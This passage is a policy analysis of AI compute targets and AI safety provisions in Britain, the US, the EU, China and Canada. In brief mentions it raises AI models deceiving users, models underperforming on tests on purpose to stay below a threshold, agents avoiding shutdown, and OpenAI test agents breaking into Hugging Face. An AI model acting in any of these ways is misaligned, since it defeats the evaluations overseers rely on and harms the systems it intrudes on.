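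Cambridge has since added the Zenith supercomputer. Most of the remaining increase depends on a £750 million supercomputer that the government announced in June 2026. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a first phase using up to 10 megawatts (MW) should start in early 2028, and the full machine, using 20 to 30 MW, in the financial year 2029/30. If this machine had to supply all 399 exaflops, it would need about 13 exaflops per megawatt, three or four times Isambard-AI's figure. That looks possible with 2029 chips, and Zenith and a planned cloud service will supply part of the total.

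The timing is tighter, because the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* gives 2030 as the year the new machine goes live, which is also the target year for the whole AIRR. A one-year delay would be enough to miss the target, and the European exascale machine was two or three years late. In July 2026 the department was still asking universities and other organizations whether they could host the new machine.

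The budget for this machine includes £150 million for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a new kind of chip for inference (running AI models after training) if suppliers can deliver it. Another £250 million will go on other specialized hardware, and the last £350 million on established chips, the building and its equipment. The commitment gives a small British chip designer a date and a customer, which the equipment makers never had for 450 mm wafers.

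### What the official reviews found

The roadmap grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which listed 50 actions for the British government. A year later, the government announced in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* that it had met 38 of them. *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), by the law firm CMS, dates the review to 29 January 2026.

This gives a hit rate of 76%, but the government was assessing its own work, and the count mixes very different kinds of action. The first of the 50 actions was to set out a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months. A ministry can do that by publishing a document, and the roadmap came out in July 2025, before the government had bought any chips with the new money. The action plan had also called for a ten-year investment commitment, but the roadmap's £2 billion runs only to 2030.

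A more useful review followed in November 2026, when the government published a baseline evaluation of the AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. The contract was worth about £265,000, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts. London Economics examined whether better access to computing had led to more science, more skilled workers, wider adoption of AI and safer AI, and what had gone wrong in delivering the programme. By contrast, Open Philanthropy found that the sponsors of most old forecasting exercises never went back to check them.

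London Economics judged the first stage a clear success. According to Salmon, it called the speed of construction "remarkable" compared with the years that government projects usually take. Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. Most of the users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said using the machines had led to new innovations, products or services.

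These answers can't show what the same people would have done without the AIRR. Some would have rented chips from a cloud company, and others would have given up or done something smaller. A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1, but this estimate depends heavily on assumptions about those alternatives. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 for every £1 spent on an older machine used mainly for simulations. These two figures aren't enough to conclude that simulation is the better investment.

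The evaluation found that there was enough computing capacity during the period it covered, but that demand was nearing the limit. One reason for the rising demand is Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that gives start-ups computing time as well as money.

The evaluators also cited the November 2025 TOP500 list, which ranked Isambard-AI 11th and Dawn 92nd. Salmon notes that a year later they were 15th and 117th. They fell because other countries and companies had built faster machines.

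### Demand forecasts with doubtful units

The government also commissioned a forecast of demand from another consultancy, Technopolis. Salmon reports that Technopolis expects Britain's annual use of AI computing to rise from between 33 and 40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion hours by 2031, measured in hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

These totals are hard to believe. A year has 8,760 hours, so 33 to 40 billion chip-hours equals about four million H100s running nonstop for a year. With their servers and cooling, they would draw 5 to 6.5 gigawatts (GW), but the roadmap implies that all of Britain's data centres had a capacity of only about 2 GW in 2025. Some of the work may run abroad, though probably not enough to explain the difference. The figure for 2031 equals about 126 million H100s, which would need more than three times Britain's peak electricity demand. Even if the chips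 of 2031 were five times as efficient, they would use about 35 GW.

Confusing millions with billions doesn't explain it either. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips similar to the H100, which can supply about 48 million hours a year. If Britain's total were 33 to 40 million hours, it would be less than this one machine can supply.

The forecast growth rate may still be useful if the same error affects both totals. Demand would rise 28- to 33-fold in about five years, roughly doubling every year. This is slightly faster than the planned growth of the AIRR. But the survey behind the study is also biased. Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* asked people about their present and future use, and Technopolis acknowledges that current users of the national machines were probably overrepresented. These users have some interest in high forecasts, which support the case for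 more free computing.

Another official forecast, in the UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex*, put public-sector demand at 0.2 GW by 2030, or 20 times the combined power of Isambard-AI and Dawn. The roadmap's twentyfold target is measured in exaflops instead. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the AIRR can meet that target with far less than 20 times the power. The next machine will use 0.03 GW at most. The government could therefore meet its target and still leave most of the forecast demand unmet.

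DSIT revised its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) in April 2026. The changes include an estimate that AI computing will cause 34 to 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in Britain over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4% of the national total. The low end assumes that the electricity grid gets cleaner on schedule. The revised annex also puts water use in 2035 at 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres a year. The whole world withdraws only about four trillion cubic metres of fresh water a year, so this is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps for litres. The department deserves credit for revising its estimates in public, but the units need checking before anyone uses the figures to plan reservoirs or power lines.

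### Electricity for the Growth Zones

Most of Britain's AI computing will be private. The roadmap forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of data centres suitable for AI by 2030, three times the capacity of all its existing data centres. To attract developers, the government is designating AI Growth Zones, where it helps them get land and power. It wants each of the main sites to reach at least 500 MW by 2030 and one to pass 1 GW.

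By January 2026 it had named five zones. If all five reached the minimum sizes, they would supply 3 GW, half the forecast need. But naming a zone is an early step, like announcing a hydrogen plant, and the slowest part is often the connection to the grid. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s for enough power* (2026) reported one such delay in September. In November a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into whether Britain can build enough computing infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). The inquiry covers electricity costs, grid connections and the risk to investors, among other subjects.

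The 6 GW forecast is useful only if grid planners act on it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* urges the government to make sure the national grid operator includes the technology department's estimates in its plans. Otherwise the department and the operator will work from different forecasts, and data centres will have to wait for the operator.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

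Britain's other large public supercomputer mainly simulates things like weather, materials and aircraft. Its history is a good example of people mistaking a target for a commitment.

techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from the technology industry's trade body, traces the first government promise of an exascale computer to a 2018 roadmap by the research funding agency UKRI. An independent review that began in 2022 called for one again. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site, at a cost of about £800 million, with installation to begin in 2025.

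Labour won the election of July 2024 and shelved the project the next month. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the machine without setting aside the money, which the Conservatives disputed. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 the government revived the project with up to £750 million. That money is separate from the £750 million for the AIRR's next machine.

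The roadmap also no longer describes the Edinburgh machine as exascale. It says the machine should come online in 2027 with enough capacity to rank among "the top 5 supercomputers of today". In June 2025 the world's fifth-fastest listed machine ran at 0.56 exaflops. The Edinburgh machine could therefore meet this target at little more than half the speed first planned, and would rank lower in 2027 than the wording suggests.

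The roadmap warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. If the new machine is delayed until 2028, some researchers who use them could have less computing power than before.

The closest precedent for the Edinburgh supercomputer plan is the American fusion plan of 1976, whose dates depended on funding it never received. The strongest reason to expect a different result in Edinburgh is that the Treasury has now included the money in a spending review. Edinburgh also has the building and long experience of running supercomputers, and several manufacturers know how to make the machine it is buying.

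### A falling share of the world's AI computing

To grow twentyfold in five years, the AIRR must grow by an average of about 82% a year. It will keep its share of the world's AI computing power only if the world total grows no faster than that.

share in 2030 ÷ share in 2025 = 20 ÷ (yearly world growth)^5

| World growth per year | World total after five years | AIRR's share compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
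| 1.82-fold | 20 times | 100% |
| 2-fold | 32 times | 63% |
| 2.5-fold | 98 times | 20% |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 8% |
| 3.3-fold | 391 times | 5% |

The last row shows the growth rate since 2022 that Emberson measured in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. He works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His colleague Josh You found slower growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The two results are compatible because Emberson measured the total computing power of AI chips, while Josh You measured the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, older chips will become a smaller part of the total, and its growth will slow towards the same rate.

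On these trends, the AIRR would end the decade with between 5% and 20% of its original share of world compute. That original share was probably less than 0.1%. The decline will be uneven, because the AIRR grows in big steps when a new machine opens, while computing capacity elsewhere grows every month.

Growth in the world's AI compute may well slow before 2030. A shortage of electricity or investment could hold back AI data centres, much as heat held back clock speeds. But the slowdown would have to be severe to keep the AIRR's share from falling. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year for two years and then doubled each year, the share would still fall to 40% of its starting level.

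The roadmap itself forecasts that demand for computing "at the frontier of AI" will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, or 6.3-fold a year if that means five years from 2025. If the government believed this, its promised twentyfold increase would leave the public computing resource at 0.2% of its original size relative to the frontier.

In this respect the plan resembles the 2010 solar roadmap, whose figures seemed bold compared with the past but turned out small compared with what everyone else built. The best reason to expect a better result is that the AIRR figure is a target for what the government itself will buy, not a market forecast. The government controls the budget, delivered the first stage quickly and can raise the target if it proves too low.

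### When the share matters

How much computing power other countries have makes no difference to many users. A hospital research group that needed 1,000 chips for a month to train a model on lung scans would have used 18% of Isambard-AI in 2025, but would use less than 1% of the AIRR if it reaches 420 exaflops. A British company, Astronomical AI, has already used Isambard-AI to train models on scans for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy.

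Many projects are smaller still. UKRI offers companies grants of 10,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI or Zenith, which the full Isambard-AI machine could supply in under two hours. Technopolis found that the number of research papers mentioning AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. Most of those researchers are unlikely to need thousands of chips. They care about how much computing they can get and how long they have to wait for it.

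The share matters for people whose work has to keep pace with the leading AI models. Suppose a university group wants to study how such models learn by training a much smaller copy, and that in 2025 this would have occupied the whole AIRR for a month. If training runs for the leading models, and so for the copy, grow as fast as the world's computing power, the same study in 2030 would take five months at 2.5-fold growth and 20 months at 3.3-fold. Public bodies that test the newest models have a similar problem, as do universities trying to keep researchers who could work for an AI company.

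Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the continent's future in AI, argues that building more data centres in Europe probably won't raise the world total, because chip makers are already producing close to their maximum. If so, chips that go to one region leave fewer for the others, and a country with a small share may have to wait longer or pay whatever sellers ask.

The Tony Blair Institute, which puts Britain's share of world computing power at about 3%, thinks the country shouldn't try to compete with the leaders in training the largest models. This is probably right for a public budget of £2 billion. The roadmap leaves training on that scale to private companies, and the AIRR is much better suited to giving thousands of researchers a machine they could not otherwise afford. A twentyfold increase in research computing does little to answer the harder question of how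 much Britain should worry about running its public services on foreign models and in foreign data centres.

### The United States

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 policy actions, such as faster permits for data centres and power lines, and usually names the agency responsible. Like the hydrogen roadmap of 2002, it has very few dates. The big difference is that there is demand for computing infrastructure, whereas hydrogen cars lacked it. In 2025 the largest cloud companies alone had committed more than $300 billion to such infrastructure, according to the British roadmap. The plan mostly aims to remove obstacles for companies that already want to build.

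One of its smaller actions concerns the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the American counterpart of the AIRR. The NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. It relies on 13 other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government, which makes it cheap to run but means its capacity depends partly on what the partners choose to give.

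The Genesis Mission has much firmer deadlines. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models in a single platform for research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list the available computing resources and 240 days to review which laboratories could run experiments with robots. By 21 August 2026, day 270, it was to "seek to demonstrate" an initial version of the platform on at least one of the challenges.

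The department published 26 challenges in February 2026, about three weeks after the deadline. But the order only required it to send the list to the White House, which it may have done on time. The August deadline is lenient because the department only had to try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge of its choosing, and a demonstration would count even if no outside scientist used the platform.

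The engineers on DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle ended up working toward the next demonstration, and the Department of Energy's laboratories could do the same. A laboratory with 270 days to show results has an incentive to present something it had almost finished anyway. But the department has two advantages that the vehicle project lacked. Its own scientists are the intended users, as the navy's officers were for the battle-management system, and they can start with general-purpose AI models that already work.

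The mission's main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year. No one will be able to tell whether the goal has been met unless the department chooses a measure early and publishes a baseline. The number of papers would be easy to count but a poor measure, because AI can now produce papers very cheaply and the count could double with no gain in knowledge.

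### China

China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy set targets for the uptake of "intelligent terminals" and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and cars, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for the user. The uptake figures are outcome targets, which are rare among current plans, and they concern the use of AI more than its invention.

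These targets don't clearly define what counts towards them. China could pass 70% through ordinary phone sales if every phone that comes with an AI assistant counts, but the target is much harder to meet if the owner has to use the assistant every week. The 2017 plan's target for "related industries" was also poorly defined.

A rough comparison suggests that the pace is possible. China's official internet survey counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025, an increase from about 18% to 36% of the population in six months. Reaching 70% by the end of 2027 would require a further rise of less than 14 percentage points a year. The 2030 target is harder, because the last third of a population is usually the slowest to adopt anything. The strongest reason to expect success is that the products already exist and are cheap, whereas the chip targets derived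 from Made in China 2025 required companies to learn to make things they couldn't yet make.

China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion on data centres. That is a very large sum for a single plan, but slightly less than American cloud companies committed in 2025 alone. The figure measures only spending, and China's chip industry showed that spending does not guarantee much. Data centres full of slower chips would use more electricity for the same work, and local governments competing for projects could build too many data centres in the wrong places, as they did with car factories. The plan would, however, give Chinese chip makers a large and reliable group of buyers, as the country's battery makers once had.

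### The European Union

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The think tank interface describes two kinds of site in the plan. A network of 19 "AI factories", each with computing power equal to up to 25,000 H100 chips, will serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. Five "gigafactories", each equal to at least 100,000 H100s, are for training and running the largest models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* explains that the AI factories are mostly upgrades to existing European supercomputers, while the gigafactories would be new facilities.

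The H100 equivalent is a useful unit for comparisons. Britain's 420 AI exaflops would take about 109,000 chips like those in Isambard-AI, so the whole AIRR in 2030 would be roughly the size of one minimum-size gigafactory.

A fixed number of H100 equivalents loses value with every year of delay. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a gigafactory that opens three years late will have about a sixteenth of the share of world capacity it would have had on time. In 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest, then missed its own end-of-year deadline for the formal call for bids.

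In green hydrogen, companies announced far more than they built. Expressions of interest in AI gigafactories could go the same way, so they deserve caution until somebody signs a contract for the site, the power and the chips. The best reason to expect a different outcome is that AI computing has paying customers, which green hydrogen mostly lacked. It is less clear that those customers will choose a European gigafactory over an American cloud company, particularly if the gigafactory opens late with older chips.

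### Canada

Canada has pledged 500 MW of computing capacity for AI. Each H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so this would run roughly 350,000 of them. Newer chips would provide considerably more computing power from the same power supply.

A target in megawatts has two advantages over Britain's target in exaflops. Nobody can inflate the figure by switching to lower-precision arithmetic, and it goes out of date more slowly because the owner of a 500 MW site can replace old chips with better ones. But a building full of obsolete chips would meet the target as well as one full of new chips, and an empty building with a large power connection might too, depending on how the government counts capacity.

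Hydrogen developers also announced their plans in units of power, long before most of them had decided to invest. Canada's progress is therefore best measured by how many of the 500 megawatts have a signed grid connection and a customer. Canada has better prospects than most countries of securing both, because several provinces have large supplies of hydroelectric power and in 2024 the federal government promised up to C$2 billion for AI computing, part of it to help Canadian companies and researchers pay for what they use.

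## The safety provisions of current AI plans

The governments buying computing power for AI have also promised to limit the harm it could do, but few of these promises are as easy to check as a target in exaflops or megawatts. The American government met its deadline for a system to test powerful models but didn't publish the system, and the EU has postponed large parts of its AI law by 12 to 16 months. A measurable quantity, protected money, a responsible body and outside review helped earlier safety provisions work, and the new provisions can fairly be judged on the same four features.

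### Research promises in the American action plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has sections on understanding, controlling and testing AI as well as on data centres. It recommends that DARPA start a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model gives the answers it does), control, and robustness against attempts to trick a model. It also recommends that other agencies publish guidelines for testing AI and meet researchers at least twice a year to compare methods.

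Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the call for investment in this research as the heart of the plan. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from a conservative think tank, listed interpretability among the gaps where the government might need to do more. Both views are reasonable, because the plan chose sensible subjects and named agencies to work on them but set no budget for the work. The White House (2025) said the administration would carry out the plan's actions "in the coming weeks and months", which is too vague to show whether any action is late. Readers can check whether DARPA started a programme, but the plan gives them no way to tell whether the research made any model safer. The nanotechnology safety strategy of 2008 had the same weakness.

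### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set firmer dates on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, it was a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign in May. The order is mainly about cyberattacks, and it created a procedure for new models:

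1. Security agencies develop secret tests of how well a model can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
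4. The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that the partners can strengthen their defences early.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require licences for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks in the order, along with the agencies responsible for them. Eight have due dates, either 30 or 60 days after the signing, so the order is much more precise than the action plan. But two of the eight only require officials to "prioritize" defending their computers, which is hard to check. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for one of its main tasks, a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

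The tests are also narrow. They would not cover a model that was bad at hacking, even if it routinely deceived its users. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards AI security.

### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration said it had met its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the government also didn't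 disclose when companies would start using the framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

There is a good case for making the tests voluntary. Officials produced this framework in two months, while Congress can't agree on an AI law. Companies may also show more of their work to officials who can't use it to refuse them a licence. BGR calls the framework "a workable starting point", and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, says it could lead to more substantial federal oversight.

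Chip makers kept a voluntary promise on greenhouse gases, probably because they feared losing access to the gases. AI developers also have something to lose. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so companies know that the government can act against them even without a licensing system.

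The case for secrecy is strongest for the test problems. If the NSA published them, developers could train models to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose and stay below the threshold. Some tests may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing those tests would help attackers. Developers also need to keep their designs secret.

These reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but wanted to see the standards, the structure and how the process works. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could entrench those companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*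 (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. The paper proposes having federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on money from AI developers. These checks would take extra time, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

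The government could publish how many models it tested each year, and how many were above the threshold, without giving attackers much help. Unless it publishes at least that much, outsiders can't tell whether it is reviewing models carefully or hardly at all.

### The independence of CAISSI

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models could provide some of this outside review. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

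In June 2026 the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration had also hired and fired a director of the centre within days in April. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

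In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Neither article gives an example of this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect while the centre isn't publishing.

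Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, because its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some members of the president's party want the centre to publish again. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible. Budd, a Republican, pointed out that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. This argument is strong because a secret report can't warn a business choosing a model.

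### The companies' joint commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Under its main provisions, described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

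In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. His objection is serious because a company that spends months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

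The agreement has included dates since December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026 and set standards for model control and board reviews in January. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but hiring is an input target. The audits will be much more useful if auditors can see unreleased models, test them against a published standard and report problems publicly. The chip makers also used third parties to collect their emissions figures, but only after agreeing on what to measure.

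### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for serious dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. It also researches safeguards and advises the government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it to emphasize crime and national security. The government created it without legislation, so it relies on developers to let it test their models.

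The institute has more protected money than CAISSI. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million. That is about 15% of the government's yearly funding for public computing, which is £2 billion in total, or about £400 million a year until 2030. The Human Genome Project's ethics programme received a smaller share, 3 to 5% of the project's budget, but private companies pay for most AI development and did not pay for most of the American genome project.

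The institute's access to computing power is less secure. The institute has advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but this figure included the exascale programme that ministers shelved in 2024 and later revived. Priority access also doesn't guarantee a fixed share. If the government reserved 3 to 5% of the AIRR for safety work, the institute would have 13 to 21 AI exaflops in 2030, about as much as the whole AIRR had in 2025. That would be plenty for running many tests, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, but it wouldn't let the institute train its own copies of leading models to study how dangerous behaviour develops.

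In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others made Britain another voluntary promise by signing the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles, so they don't give the institute any new powers.

### The EU's changing timetable

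The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and its provisions start to apply on a series of dates, so readers can check whether each one starts on time, as they would with any other dated plan.

| Step | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | On time |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | On time |
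| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Missed |
| Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Date unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The long delays happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but companies need a standard that specifies what this means for a program that sorts job applications. The standards bodies were originally due to finish in April 2025 but fell well behind. The planners had set a date that depended on other people's work, as DARPA did when it scheduled vehicle demonstrations before the vision research was ready.

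Openly postponing the rules was better than enforcing them before anyone knew how to follow them. But people who apply for jobs or deal with the police will wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

The EU AI Act's dates for the most capable models didn't move. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. This safety provision comes closest to having all four features: a number, a responsible body (the European Commission's AI Office), fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide sales, and some outside evaluation under the code of practice. But the number measures the size of the training run, which gives little direct evidence of how safe the model is.

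### China's measurable tests

China's standard for generative AI services has some of the most precise safety requirements in any of these countries. A company has to keep at least 2,000 test questions. When it tests its model on a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last rule prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing almost everything.

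The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can keep a chatbot off the market if it fails the tests. A body with real power is therefore responsible for enforcing the rules, though it isn't independent of the government and the public can't see most of the test results. The tests deal mainly with what a model writes, not with whether an agent could break into a computer or avoid being shut down.

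China's newer documents cover these dangers in more general terms. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and recommends grading risks by severity. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for action against models' unexplained decisions, false statements and discrimination. The policy gives percentages and dates for the spread of AI devices and agents but none for reducing these problems. The 2017 plan's promise of more complete AI laws by 2030 is also hard to measure.

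### How the provisions compare

| Provision | Measurable quantity | Protected money | Responsible body | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American testing framework | Secret threshold | None | NSA director for the threshold | None made public |
| Companies' joint commitment | Dates for hiring auditors and board reviews | Companies pay | Each company's board | Auditors the companies hire |
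| British institute | None for results | About £60 million a year | Institute for testing only | It reviews companies by agreement |
| EU rules for the largest models | Size of training run | No fixed share | AI Office, with fines | Required in some cases |
| Chinese chatbot rules | Pass rates for answers | Companies pay | Internet regulator | Regulator's own checks |

None of these provisions measures the harm itself, as the chip makers' emissions goal did. But governments could set targets for things they can already count, such as the share of leading models that outsiders test before release or the number of days a developer takes to report a break-in.

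### Counting safety and computing promises

A count of the promises in two plans only partly supports the impression that compute promises are more precise than safety promises. A promise counts as precise if it has a result that an outsider could check and either a due date or a fixed frequency. It counts as a safety promise if its main purpose is to find, prevent or limit harm from AI.

| Plan | Computing promises that pass | Safety promises that pass |
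|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 12 |

The British computing promises are the plan's six actions on AI infrastructure. The two that pass are a long-term infrastructure plan within six months and a twentyfold increase in the AIRR by 2030. The two safety promises are to keep supporting the AI Security Institute and to invest in tools for checking AI systems. The plan also requires regulators to report every year on how they have helped AI-driven innovation and growth, rather than on harm.

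For the American plan, the count covers seven recommendations on permits and land for data centres and twelve on interpretability, evaluations and national security risks. Only one passes, a safety recommendation that promises meetings at least twice a year. The plan is therefore vague about both data centres and safety, though slightly more precise about safety.

These numbers are small, and another reader might classify some of the promises differently. The British actions on regulators, for example, have some connection with safety. The gap also depends on the choice of documents. Britain's later compute roadmap has many more figures for chips and power, while Executive Order 14409 gave American security work firm dates that the action plan lacked.

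### Plans for 2030 and forecasts for 2027

Many current AI plans run to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said this would probably happen in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029.

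Most of the older technology forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored missed their dates, so governments shouldn't treat 2027 as a firm date. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This is better evidence than a guess about a future breakthrough, but the estimate may not apply to other companies, and progress could slow if experiments still need scarce chips.

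A government can act on the forecast without accepting it. Even if it sees only a one in four chance that AI of this kind will arrive by the end of 2027, any safeguard planned for 2030 has at least a one in four chance of being too late. Some safeguards are due in time, including the companies' audits and the EU's rules for the largest models. But the EU's rules for high-risk uses start only at the end of 2027 or in 2028, and the American research on interpretability has no due date.

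Acting early also has drawbacks. If governments wrote detailed rules in 2026 and AI systems turned out to work differently than expected, those rules might have to be revised, as the EU had to revise its draft law to cover general-purpose models.

Safeguards can also cover the wrong stage of a model's development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The American order provided for a review before release, which would not have prevented an attack during testing. The framework for that review also wasn't due until August. The EU's rules require developers to report serious incidents, but only after the harm has occurred.

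### Safety steps tied to capability

Planners can deal with uncertain dates by tying each safety step to what AI can do instead of to the calendar. A government or company chooses a dangerous ability, designs a test for it, sets a threshold and decides in advance what will happen if a model crosses that threshold. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended company network without help, its developer might have to keep it off the open internet and let outsiders check its security before release.

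Several developers have had policies of this kind since 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. The American framework also uses a capability threshold for its "covered frontier models", although developers don't have to do anything when a model passes it. The EU uses a simpler threshold, the size of a training run, which is easy to measure but will become less reliable as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

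The main advantage of tying safety steps to capability is that the steps work under different forecasts. The safeguards start when dangerous abilities arrive, so if that happens in 2035 rather than 2027, companies don't spend the eight years in between following rules they didn't need.

But a threshold has to leave enough time to act. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, a developer tests for it every four months, and the safeguard takes eight months to build. A model could pass the threshold just after one test, and nobody would know until the next. The ability would then keep growing for eight months while engineers built the safeguard.

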